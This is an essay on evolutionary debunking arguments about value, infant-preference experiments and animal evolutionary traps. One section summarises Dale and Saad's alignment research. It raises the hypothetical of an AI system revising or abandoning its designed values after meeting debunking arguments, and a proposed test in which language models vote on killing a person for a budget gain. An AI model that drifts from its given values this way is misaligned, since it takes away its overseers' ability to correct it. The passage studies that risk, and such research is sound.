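For the first step, Street points to judgements that are common across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should help those who help us. She contrasts them with judgements that people could have made but don't, such as that someone's kindness is a reason to punish him. Ancestors who valued their own survival and cared for their offspring left more descendants, which explains why people make the first kind of judgement and not the second. Chimpanzees also seem to feel moved to protect their young and to return favours.

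She suggests that our ancestors inherited "basic evaluative tendencies" rather than finished moral beliefs. These tendencies are unreflective feelings that a situation calls for some response, such as a bird's pull toward feeding its chicks. Selection acted directly on them, and they in turn influenced the judgements people make when they can speak and reflect. If we had evolved as lions did, she says, males might feel that circumstances demanded killing another male's offspring, and our considered morality would be different too.

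Street's argument threatens innate drives most directly, because an innate drive is very close to what she calls a basic evaluative tendency. Epicurus and the Stoics looked at newborns precisely because schooling, argument and experience had not yet shaped them, as they shape an adult's opinion about fair taxation. But the motives that remain without those influences are the ones on which selection acted most directly. If selection had nothing to do with what is really good, a newborn's drives are about the worst evidence of value a realist could choose.

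Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might get there, but only by luck. A realist may answer that reflection can correct the course, and people do give up some of what their instincts suggest. Street replies that reflection always tests some values against others. If selection distorted all of them, the values people use for the test are distorted too.

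The fourth step concerns realists who say that natural selection made our ancestors good at recognising value, as it made cheetahs fast. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which valuing something works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. A value judgement links a situation to a useful response, whether or not the judgement is true. Her explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths about value, and clearer because it is obvious how caring for children leads to more surviving children. Beliefs about predators are different, since we can't explain why those beliefs were useful without mentioning the predators.

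Street also thinks her account explains more than the view that selection favoured the recognition of moral truths. For example, people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This is puzzling on the rival view, because many people now think that being an outsider is no reason for worse treatment. On Street's account, selection favoured the tendency because those who had it mainly helped relatives and people likely to return the help.

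The Stoics could answer this kind of doubt by appealing to providence. Anyone who rejects providence but still treats an animal's impulses as a guide to what is valuable needs another explanation of why those impulses are reliable.

### What realists and anti-realists say

Some realists defend the tracking account. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail and that it is less implausible than most people have assumed. The account does not require every attitude favoured by selection to be correct, so a defender could treat hostility to outsiders as an error, just as vision is generally reliable but subject to illusions. But while we can detect an optical illusion by measuring the lines, a realist who wants to show that hostility is the error and parental care the success has to use the moral judgements whose reliability is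 in question.

Others deny that selection needed to track moral truth. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors toward judgements that favoured survival, so if he is right, many of those judgements are true even though no ability to detect moral truth helped produce them. This removes the coincidence, but it assumes that survival is good, which is just what selection would have led us to believe. Philosophers mainly dispute how much that matters. Realists can say that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. Street can answer that the best explanation of our beliefs about fires and cliffs includes the fires and cliffs themselves, while our values are best explained without any independent values.

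Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Either way, he concludes, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about moral knowledge. This may be correct, but it is of limited help to someone who hoped to learn from infants what to value, because they would first have to know whether the claim was true.

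Another reply is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, a 2011 course handout, sets out the common response that if selection undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief. Yet it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe should depend on our attitudes. Street agrees that her dilemma extends to reasons for belief, so the reply should persuade only people who find that result harder to accept than a flaw in her argument.

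Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. "Before life began, nothing was valuable", she writes. She gives the example of a view on which a person has a reason if the judgement that he has it would survive when he weighed all his values against one another. On this view, selection may have supplied many of those values, but it could not have led them away from an independent truth, because there is none. A person can still be wrong to think, for example, that someone's being an outsider is a reason to treat her worse, if that judgement would not survive the weighing.

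Innate drives regain some importance on this view because many people's values begin with them. But they have no special authority, since each has to hold up when judged against the others and against whatever the person has learned to care about since. The drawback is that the result depends on who is reflecting. Creatures that evolved as lions did might still approve of killing another male's young after any amount of reflection, and on this view they would not be making a mistake. Realists find that unacceptable. Street can only reply that we condemn the killing by our own values, which are the only ones we have to judge with.

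### Does pleasure escape the doubt?

The Epicureans said that we feel the goodness of pleasure as directly as we feel the heat of fire. Neil Sinhababu develops a modern version of this idea in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*. His argument starts from moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. History is full of such moral disagreements, and because Sinhababu takes morality to be objective, he infers that at least one side in each is mistaken. He concludes from so much error that people's usual ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, and that we should keep only the moral beliefs that come from some unusually reliable source.

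Sinhababu thinks phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward to find out what an experience is like, is a reliable source of beliefs about value. He says a person who is enjoying something can notice that the experience is good, just as a person looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and is convinced again. He believes this also answers Street and Joyce, because the belief that pleasure is good would have a reliable source even if evolution had made our other beliefs about value unreliable.

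Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reach a similar view with a different argument. They argued in 2012, as Dale and Saad report, that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Selection does seem unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), they also defend hedonism, appealing to what we know of pleasure and pain from experiencing them.

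Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. She asks whether the sensation is still a pain. If it is, then pain is not always bad in itself, because a patient who came to enjoy the sensation would seem to have no reason, from the sensation alone, to stop it. If it isn't, then the sufferer's aversion is part of what makes a sensation a pain, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude. She thinks the same argument applies to pleasure.

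A realist can accept the second answer and say that agony, including the aversion that is part of it, is bad whatever the sufferer or anyone else believes about its value. Someone who decides that another person's agony doesn't matter would then be mistaken. Street would not count this as realism, because she defines realism as the view that value is independent of all evaluative attitudes, even unreflective ones. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as realism.

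Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), raises a more serious difficulty for introspection. Hedonists of this kind compare the goodness of pleasure to the redness of an experience of red, which seems to leave no room for a gap between appearance and reality. But if the value of pleasure is something over and above the pleasure, being directly acquainted with the pleasure does not acquaint us with its value. If the value is nothing over and above the pleasure, introspection may well reveal it, but we can still ask Moore's question of whether an experience that feels good is worth pursuing. Sinhababu's comparison with brightness does not settle this, because "bright" only describes the experience, whereas "good" is also supposed to imply that somebody has a reason to act.

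Even if introspection succeeds, it supports only the claim that pleasure is good, not that whatever a creature innately pursues is good. If a man enjoys driving a stranger away, his pleasure counts for something, though the stranger's fear may count for more. The man's hostility gives him no further reason to act. Epicurus would then be right that pleasure is good, but anyone could confirm this by tasting honey, without evidence from infants.

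### Debunked values and artificial intelligence

The same doubts matter to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on appropriate values. Many technical proposals assume that the right values are human preferences. Dale and Saad point out that these include the preferences of sadists, and that evolution shaped many of the rest. They argue that debunking arguments matter to alignment even if they fail, because they should affect how confident designers are in different values and might change what an AI system pursues. They do not claim that any of these arguments succeeds.

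Dale and Saad's argument has three parts, the first of which concerns whether the problem of choosing an AI system's values has a solution at all. If evolution left our values completely and irreparably wrong, designers cannot even guess which values to build in. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, does not help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider arguments that reject all our values the least plausible kind. Narrower arguments still matter, because one that undermined our belief in the special importance of human beings would leave designers unsure how to compare human interests with those of AI systems.

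Dale and Saad think that Street's view only partly removes the worry, even though values that depend on our attitudes can't miss an independent truth. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people would accept on reflection with full information, and that people would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong if they learned the evolutionary history of their attitude to waste. That history is then evidence against the belief, with no independent moral truth involved.

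The second part assumes that the problem has a solution and considers how debunking limits it. A designer who wants a system to follow people's preferences may find that people want their own values to take account of evolutionary evidence. A designer who combines many people's preferences has to decide whose to include. If evolved hostility toward outsiders thoroughly shaped some of the preferences the designer measures, there may be grounds for leaving those out. The same reasoning could count against excluding the preferences of digital minds, if people exclude them only because of a bias that suited our ancestors.

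The third part is about training. Hiding debunking arguments from a capable system is unlikely to work, since it could find them on the internet or reconstruct them. If it first encounters them after release, it might change its values then. Training it to accept only the good arguments is also risky, because it might generalize from them wrongly. For example, it might rightly give up a prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling, then stop treating friends and family as important for the same reason. It might also notice that humans chose its initial values and ask why it should trust those values.

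Dale and Saad conclude that designers should prefer systems that change their values too little in response to debunking arguments over systems that change them too much, as long as people can correct the systems later. They reason that an improper response to these arguments could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a proper response would not make an otherwise dangerous system safe.

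To achieve this, they propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misled one member would then probably fail to persuade the others. As a test, they suggest giving three versions of the language model GPT-4 different moral theories, showing them invented evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad, and asking them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The models would not know that the person is imaginary. The design passes if at least one of them votes against the killing.

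The paper describes this experiment but reports no results, and Dale and Saad say that experiments will largely have to settle whether the approach works. They also admit that it suits only situations in which doing nothing for a while is safe, which excludes motorway driving. The case for caution is still persuasive where mistakes could be irreversible. However, a system that is slow to give up human values will also be slow to give up the bad ones. If it has learned to favour insiders, it will go on doing so until someone notices and corrects it, and the people responsible for correcting it may share the bias.

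## What do infants want before anyone teaches them?

Every version of the cradle argument depends on a factual claim about what newborns pursue. Ancient writers supported it with whatever they had noticed about babies and animals, while psychologists now test infants under controlled conditions. An experiment can reveal a drive by measuring whether an infant works to get something or struggles to get away from it. If it measures only whether the infant reacts differently to two things, it can show that the infant tells them apart, but not that it wants either.

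An infant who looks longer at one picture than another shows a looking preference, which can be hard to interpret. OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, describes the psychologist Shari Liu's work on experiments in which babies look longer at a ball that seems to float in mid-air. They may look longer because the ball breaks the rules they expect objects to follow, or only because the sight is new.

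### Sweet, bitter, sour and salty

Taste gives some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can record both a baby's face and how much it drinks. Young infants smack their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and so do the young of other animals. Crandall and colleagues add that sugar activates the body's own opioids, which relieve pain and contribute to liking. The effect is strong enough that doctors use sugar solutions to dull the pain of injections and newborn blood tests. An Epicurean would welcome this finding, since the same substance appears to please newborns and relieve their pain.

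The faces alone do not prove that the baby feels pleasure. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner found that babies born without most of the forebrain made much the same faces at sweet and bitter tastes as healthy newborns, so the expressions may be reflexes. The formula experiment by Fomon and colleagues is better evidence of a drive because it measured how much infants drank.

Newborns react to bitter tastes by gaping and wrinkling their foreheads. Poisonous plants are often bitter, and *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* suggests that this explains the aversion. But many green vegetables are bitter too, and people who taste bitterness unusually strongly tend to like broccoli and its relatives less. Bitterness is a proxy for poison, as sweetness is for calories, and the drive to avoid it also keeps some children from eating nutritious food.

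The evidence about sour tastes is less consistent. According to *The Influence of Taste Liking*, newborns purse their lips at strong sour solutions, which looks like dislike, yet infants have drunk as much water with citric acid as plain water. By about a year and a half, between a fifth and a third of children prefer a very sour sugar solution, and these children are more likely to eat fruit. The newborns' expressions show that they can taste sourness, but not that they have a drive to avoid it.

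Newborns' reactions to salt are even harder to interpret. Babies one to four days old show no clear expression when they taste salty water, and *Infants’ and Children’s Salt Taste Perception and Liking* explains that they may be indifferent to the taste or unable to detect it yet. So newborns have few demonstrated food preferences. *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* concludes that infants are born liking sweetness and disliking bitterness, and learn their other taste preferences through exposure.

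### Clara Davis lets infants choose their own food

In the 1920s the American paediatrician Clara Davis tested whether appetite could guide a whole diet. Her 1928 paper described three newly weaned infants, and *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, a medical lecture on food and disease, recounts her procedure. The infants chose from common natural foods, served unmixed, unseasoned, and either raw or simply cooked. A nurse could not offer or suggest anything. She could take up a spoonful only when an infant reached for a dish or pointed to it, and she could put it in the infant's mouth only if the infant opened it.

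Davis later extended the experiment to fifteen children and summarised it in *Results of the Self-Selection of Diets by Young Children* (1939). The children started at between six and eleven months old, and some continued for several years. They chose from a list of 34 foods. No two settled on the same diet, and some of their meals, such as a breakfast of orange juice and liver, would have alarmed a dietitian. But they grew well and were healthy. One boy who arrived with rickets drank cod-liver oil from a glass on his tray until he had recovered, and then stopped.

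The range of foods Davis offered explains much of the general result without assuming that infants have a drive toward whatever their bodies need. The foods included fruit, vegetables, whole grains, eggs, milk, fish and meat, including liver and kidneys, but no sugar or sweetened food. An infant who ate enough and varied its choices would probably have had a good diet whatever guided those choices. The boy with rickets fits the idea of such a drive, but he was only one child.

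Davis herself called the food list the trick in the experiment, and concluded that adults should decide which foods to make available. She had hoped to repeat the experiment with processed foods as well, but the money ran out during the Depression.

The children's choices were also partly learned. At first they put almost anything in their mouths, including spoons and paper, and learned by tasting what they liked. Davis's results are good evidence that infants want to eat, that they prefer some foods to others, and that they can safely follow those preferences when every option is wholesome. The results do not show that infants want nutrition, or that the children would have stayed healthy if one dish had held sweets.

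### Do toddlers keep walking because they enjoy it?

Seneca thought that a child who keeps getting up in tears after falling must be after something other than pleasure. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) filmed infants playing freely in a laboratory playroom and found that 12- to 19-month-olds averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. Daily estimates depend on how long researchers assume a child is on its feet. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* gives about 9,000 steps a day for toddlers who are learning to walk well. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?*, an analysis of home videos, confirms that children fall less often as they gain experience.

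Infants keep trying to walk even though they fall every few minutes, which seems to support Seneca. But his argument also requires the falls to hurt. Danyang Han and Adolph (2021) checked this in *The Impact of Errors in Infant Development*, using videos of 563 falls by 138 infants aged 13 to 19 months. The infants fussed after only 4% of the falls and were usually playing again within seconds. They are small and do not fall far, and they usually catch themselves before their heads or bodies hit the ground. Toddlers who weep when they fall, as Seneca describes, are therefore unusual, and most toddlers' persistence doesn't show much willingness to suffer.

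Walking also brings an immediate benefit. Adolph and colleagues found that infants who had just begun to walk travelled farther and faster than experienced crawlers but fell at similar rates. This could explain why infants continue to walk once they have started, but not why they first let go of the furniture, because they cannot yet know that walking will be faster.

Infants move around even when there are no toys to reach. In *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, Justine Hoch and colleagues (2019) put some 15-month-olds in a room full of toys and others in a room without any. Toys affected where the infants went, but to the researchers' surprise, both groups moved around equally often.

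This is strong evidence of a drive to move, and it counts against the view that infants walk only to reach something pleasant. It does not settle the dispute between the Stoics and the Epicureans, because moving may itself be pleasant. To decide between them, researchers would need to measure a child's enjoyment separately from its persistence, perhaps from its facial expressions, and see whether it keeps practising movements it does not enjoy. Even if it does, that would not show that the child practises for the sake of its own development, which is a much more complicated aim than moving about.

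### Faces

Newborns look more at a pattern of three dark shapes arranged like two eyes and a mouth than at the same shapes in another arrangement. According to *Face detection mechanisms*, researchers have found this preference within minutes of birth and even in the womb. Newly hatched chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face have a similar preference. The animals matter because most human newborns have had several hours of visual experience by the time anyone tests them (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011, *The Evolution of Social Orienting*), while an experimenter can make sure that a chick has had none.

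Newborns may not prefer faces as such. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes the "top-heavy" hypothesis, which holds that newborns like any pattern with more in its upper half because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. In support of this, one team found that newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they resembled faces. If newborns are instead looking for eyes, the preference should disappear when the shapes are light on a dark background. Other researchers tested this and found no preference for the upright pattern, but *Face perception and processing in early infancy* warns that reversing the contrast might simply make the patterns harder for newborns to see.

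The preference also changes with age. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that most studies find no preference for still pictures of faces in infants between one and three months old, and that the preference returns after about three and a half months. By then the infant has seen many faces.

Infants also differ widely from one another, so an average preference in a group does not mean that every infant has it. In a 2025 study, *Infants' Visual Preference for Upright Faces During the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan*, one infant of four to five months spent about 85% of its looking time on the upright masked faces, while another spent about 42%.

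A baby's tendency to turn toward three blobs is a crude looking preference. The baby does not yet want company or care about anyone, although the habit might give it a starting point for learning about people later.

### Helpers and hinderers

J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported stronger evidence of a social preference in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Infants aged six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape pushed it up from behind, and in others a third shape pushed it down. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer. All twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral shape, which had moved up or down the hill without touching the climber.

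If infants like those who help others, that liking would look like one of Mencius's sprouts of goodness. Reaching for something is better evidence of wanting it than looking at it is. But an infant who reaches for a helper wants to touch or hold it, and may not want to help anyone.

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argues that striking events in the films, rather than help, attract the infants. In the original scenes, the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper because it appeared with the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, infants chose the hinderer.

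Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the new films had also changed the climber's eyes. The original climber's eyes pointed steadily uphill, which made its goal clear, but the new climber's eyes moved about. She found that infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked toward its goal. This answers the bouncing explanation well, but it makes the effect more fragile, because the effect depends on where a wooden shape's eyes point.

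Other laboratories had trouble finding the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a related experiment in which a puppet could not open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt reproduced the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

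The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of researchers who repeat well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. Its paper *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories tested about a thousand infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old, of whom 567 remained in the analysis after exclusions. All the infants watched standard films of the hill. Among those who saw one character help the climber and another hinder it, about 49% chose the helper. Among those who saw an inanimate object in place of the climber, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

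Michael Frank, who took part in the project, argues in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that this failure has two plausible explanations: the original result may have been a false positive, or these films may have failed to produce a real effect, perhaps because they moved too quickly. The large sample of a thousand babies doesn't rule out the second explanation, because they all saw the same small set of films. Frank admits that this explanation is not comforting either, because experts, including Hamlin, designed the films together and still could not produce the effect. In an interview on the podcast It's Innate (*Episode 32*), Hamlin also discusses her recent difficulty repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

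Pooling all the studies gives a more favourable result. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a preprint written after the failed replication, combines 181 results from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old. It estimates that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The analysis includes unpublished work and detected no publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes and leave out failures. Margoni and Surian had found signs of such bias in their 2018 analysis.

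The new estimate may still be too high, because larger studies found smaller effects. That often happens when small studies that find little or no effect go unpublished. The effect's size also depended on whether infants saw a live show or a film, which fits Frank's suggestion that the method matters.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) suggests another reason for the disagreement. It reports that infants looked more at a character who had helped another with a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, since an infant reaches only once and may do so for any number of reasons. That may be right, but if infants look at helpers without reliably reaching for them, the evidence suggests they can tell helpers from hinderers and weakens the claim that they want to be near helpers.

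The ManyBabies result should count for more than any of the earlier small studies, because the researchers published their plan in advance and reported the outcome whatever it was. It is good evidence against a strong preference for helpers that appears in every version of the hill scene, but infants may still have a weak preference that depends on the scene and on how researchers measure it. Testing more infants might not settle the question. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 review of ten years of ManyBabies projects, concludes that current methods have limitations that larger samples cannot fix.

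### Helping and hindering at five days old

Even six-month-olds have watched people help one another, so Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*. At a hospital in Catania, Italy, each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that repeatedly showed two short films side by side, in two trials of up to a minute each. The characters in the films were plain grey balls without faces.

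In the first experiment, 18 newborns saw one film of a ball approaching another and one of a ball moving away. They looked at the approach for an average of 44.5 seconds and at the avoidance for 25.1 seconds. Another 18 looked equally at two nearly identical films in which one of the balls never moved by itself. In the second experiment, a ball appeared to try to climb a slope, and another ball pushed it up or down. Newborns looked at the helping film for 45.6 seconds and at the hindering film for 30.1 seconds, but again showed no reliable overall preference when the ball on the slope was inert. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering films with 18 more newborns and found a similar difference. In each experiment, 14 of the 18 newborns who saw films in which both balls moved by themselves looked longer at the approach or helping film.

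The repetition makes a fluke less likely, especially because the researchers registered their plan for the third experiment in advance. But the groups were small, and the third experiment had no inert ball for comparison because Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns before she could run that comparison. The inert-ball comparison in the second experiment was also less neutral than the overall average suggests, since during the first minute newborns looked considerably longer when the ball went down the slope than when it went up.

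The newborns might also have been responding to something simpler than help. In the helping film both balls climb, whereas in the hindering film one tries to climb and the other comes down. A baby that likes to see things move the same way would look longer at the helping film, and the preference would disappear once the ball on the slope stopped moving by itself. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that newborns may prefer characters who act alike rather than characters who do good, and that the two explanations are hard to separate in films simple enough for a newborn.

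The result shows a looking preference and probably an ability to distinguish two patterns of movement. It would be surprising if newborns who looked longer at helpers did not reach for them months later, but it is possible, since the newborn's preference for faces also fades for a time.

### Preferring one's own

Some experiments suggest that infants' liking for others is selective. In *Origins of "Us" versus "Them"* (2012), Neha Mahajan and Karen Wynn let 11-month-olds choose between two foods and then showed them two puppets, one of which liked the food the infant had chosen. The infants tended to choose that puppet. They did not favour a puppet that matched them in a completely arbitrary way, so the similarity had to relate to something the infant had preferred.

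In *Not Like Me = Bad*, Hamlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) tested whether infants' preference for helpers depends on who is being helped. Infants of 9 and 14 months chose between crackers and green beans, then watched a rabbit puppet choose the same food or the other one. The rabbit later dropped a ball, which one dog puppet returned and another took away. Infants preferred the dog that returned the ball if the rabbit had shared their taste, but the dog that took it away if the rabbit had not. Across two experiments with more than 200 infants, this pattern was stronger in the 14-month-olds.

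If the result holds, some infants' preference for helpers depends on who receives the help. This would be a problem for Mencius, and for the Stoics, who held that nature's starting points are uncorrupted. But reaching for a puppet that was unkind to a stranger is weak evidence of a drive to harm strangers, since the infant may see the stranger's opponent as a friend. The experiment also relies on infants choosing between puppets, a method that has given uneven results with helpers, so it needs an equally large replication before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

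Research on race suggests that infants learn at least some group preferences within their first three months. David Kelly and colleagues (2005) stated their result in the title of their paper, *Three-Month-Olds, but Not Newborns, Prefer Own-Race Faces*. Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues (2006), in *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing*, then tested three-month-olds in Israel and Ethiopia. Infants who had seen mostly faces of their own race looked longer at those faces. Ethiopian infants living in Israel, who had regularly seen both Black and white faces, showed no preference. The infants appear to have looked longer at the kind of face they knew.

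### How much has a newborn already learned?

Nobody taught those infants about race, but by three months they had already learned from the people around them. A preference can therefore be learned without being taught. This affects all the studies of older infants, including the studies with helpers and puppets.

Testing infants earlier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because newborns have already learned some things in the womb. They know flavours from their mothers' diets, although *Are There Sensitive Periods for Food Acceptance in Infancy?* describes the effect on later eating as slight. In *Two-Day-Olds Prefer Their Native Language* (1993), Christine Moon and colleagues let newborns turn on recordings of speech by sucking on a dummy. The babies sucked to hear more of the language their mothers spoke, a preference they must have learned mostly before birth.

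Geraci and colleagues have a good reply for their own experiment. Their films are silent, and a fetus cannot see anything like them. People have approached a five-day-old baby many times, but some brought milk and others a needle for a blood test, so the baby had little reason to learn that approach is good. It had almost certainly never seen one thing push another up a slope. The reply is convincing about helping and hindering, but less so about simpler features of the films, such as things moving together, which any baby with open eyes has already seen.

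So an early preference may be learned, and an innate drive may appear late, as the drive to walk probably does. Age alone cannot show whether a preference is innate. The cradle argument also has a practical problem, because infants get better at showing what they want as they have more time to learn from other people. A one-year-old can walk across a room to get something, but has had a year of other people's company. Newborns can do little more than suck, cry, make faces and look, and even they may have learned what they want, since Moon's two-day-olds worked to hear a sound they had learned to like.

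## When do animals' instincts work against them?

Experiments can show what infants want, but not whether getting it is good for them. Biologists can study that question more directly in animals, because they can alter an animal's surroundings and count how many of its young survive. They have found many cases in which an animal follows an innate drive and loses its offspring or its life as a result.

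### Why drives respond to proxies

Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, but it can shape their behaviour only through things they can detect, and no animal can sense how many descendants it will have. A migratory bird choosing a nest site has to judge whether the place will provide food and shelter for its chicks weeks later. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that such birds often have little time to choose and so rely on indirect signs, such as the state of the vegetation. Selection therefore produces a drive toward a sign of some benefit, and that sign only needs to have accompanied the benefit in the surroundings where the drive evolved.

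An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when an animal's surroundings change. Suppose an animal finds two different foods at each meal, tastes both and eats only the sweeter one. Three foods grow where it lives. Ripe fruit has 80 calories a portion, root has 50 and leaves have 20, and the foods with more calories are sweeter. If every pair of foods is equally common, the animal eats fruit at two-thirds of its meals and root at the rest, so it averages 70 calories a meal, more than the 60 it needs to raise young.

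Now a fourth food appears that is sweeter than the others but has no calories. It is in three of the six possible pairs of foods, so the animal eats it at half its meals, and its average falls to 35 calories a meal.

| How the animal chooses | Average calories per meal, original foods | Average calories per meal, new food added |
|---|---|---|
| Eats the sweeter food | 70 | 35 |
| Chooses at random | 50 | 37.5 |
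| Eats the less sweet food | 30 | 40 |

The best of the three rules is now the worst, although the animal's drive has not changed. Selection could not have prevented this. While fruit, root and leaves were the only foods, an animal that sought sweetness and one that could measure calories would have made the same choice at every meal, so neither would have left more offspring. An outer alignment gap already existed between what evolution selected for and what the drive rewarded, but it made no difference until the new food arrived.

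The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed that some animals prefer an exaggerated imitation to the natural thing. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), he described an oystercatcher, a wading bird, that tried to sit on a much larger artificial egg instead of its own. He also found that newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call these imitations supernormal stimuli. A likely explanation for the oystercatcher's choice is that no nest ever contained an egg that large, so no bird lost offspring by preferring one, and selection never set an upper limit on the preference.

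However, exaggerated signals do not always exploit an animal's drives. Some biologists have suggested that young cuckoos get extra food from their foster parents by begging in an exaggerated way. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played cuckoo begging calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts, the swallows did not feed their young more often, and the males fed them less. The calls may still work on the cuckoo's usual hosts.

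### Insects that lay their eggs on roads

More than 300 species of aquatic insect look for water by moving toward horizontally polarised light, which is light whose waves vibrate mostly in a horizontal direction. Water polarises the light it reflects in this way, and according to *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, this used to lead insects reliably to the water they need for feeding, mating and laying eggs. But asphalt, glass and dark car bodies polarise light in the same way. *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural water polarises 30% to 70% of the light it reflects, while artificial surfaces commonly polarise 80% to 99%. A car roof can therefore attract these insects more than a pond does, much as the giant egg attracted the oystercatcher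 more than its own. Eggs laid on artificial surfaces generally all die, according to *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*.

In an ecological trap, an animal prefers a poor habitat because of a cue that used to indicate a good one. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* treats this as one case of a wider problem, the evolutionary trap, which can affect any decision that depends on a cue, including what to eat. Some seabirds, for example, swallow plastic because it resembles plankton. *Evolution of the polycrisis* applies the idea to people who eat too much sugar where it is plentiful, and notes that researchers who study humans usually call this a mismatch.

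*Horsefly reactions to black surfaces* reports that a matte surface did not attract horseflies, but a glass-covered version did. This supports the view that the flies respond to reflected light and not just to dark objects. The paper suggests putting a matte layer on solar panels, which would protect the insects without changing their drive.

Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues tested how many species are fooled by artificial surfaces. They put four trays beside water at each of 20 sites in western Mexico. Two trays were green and polarised up to about 80% of the light they reflected, and two had a shiny steel base and polarised only about 20%. One tray of each kind held water and the other was dry, so the researchers could separate the effect of polarised light from that of water. Some species of dragonfly and damselfly preferred the strongly polarising trays, while others responded more to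 water or colour. At every site, only some of the local species went to the trays.

The researchers had also expected insects in places with more cars to have evolved some resistance. Satellite images showed no cars around the most protected location and 257 around the busiest, but the insects behaved much the same everywhere. The trays attracted 130 males and only 6 females. The experiment therefore shows where males perch, patrol and fight, but very little about where females lay eggs, which is an important limitation because eggs laid on asphalt die.

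Reviews of the wider research find similar gaps. *Ecological traps* points out that most studies have measured animals' behaviour at a few neighbouring sites, whereas conservationists need to know whether whole populations decline. Swearer, Morris and colleagues say in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* that marine scientists have paid the subject little attention. Russo (2025) reviews the risk to bats around the world in *Susceptibility of bats to ecological and evolutionary traps* and says that it is still hard to understand how their traps work and what effects they have. The evidence that drives can mislead animals is strong, but it does not show how often they do, partly because researchers tend to look for traps where they expect to find them.

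### Rats that stimulate their own brains

An experimenter can also activate a drive without offering the animal anything that resembles food, water or a mate. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this partly by accident, as Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds was learning to implant electrodes in rats' brains, and his first one missed its target. The rat kept returning to the part of the table where it had received the current. When Olds switched on the current while the rat was in a different place, the rat began to prefer that place.

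In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats press a lever to stimulate their own brains electrically. They compared the time the rats spent pressing while the lever worked with the time they spent pressing after it stopped working. Rats with electrodes in some parts of the brain pressed frequently for long periods. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* adds that stimulation elsewhere either had no effect or drove the rats away.

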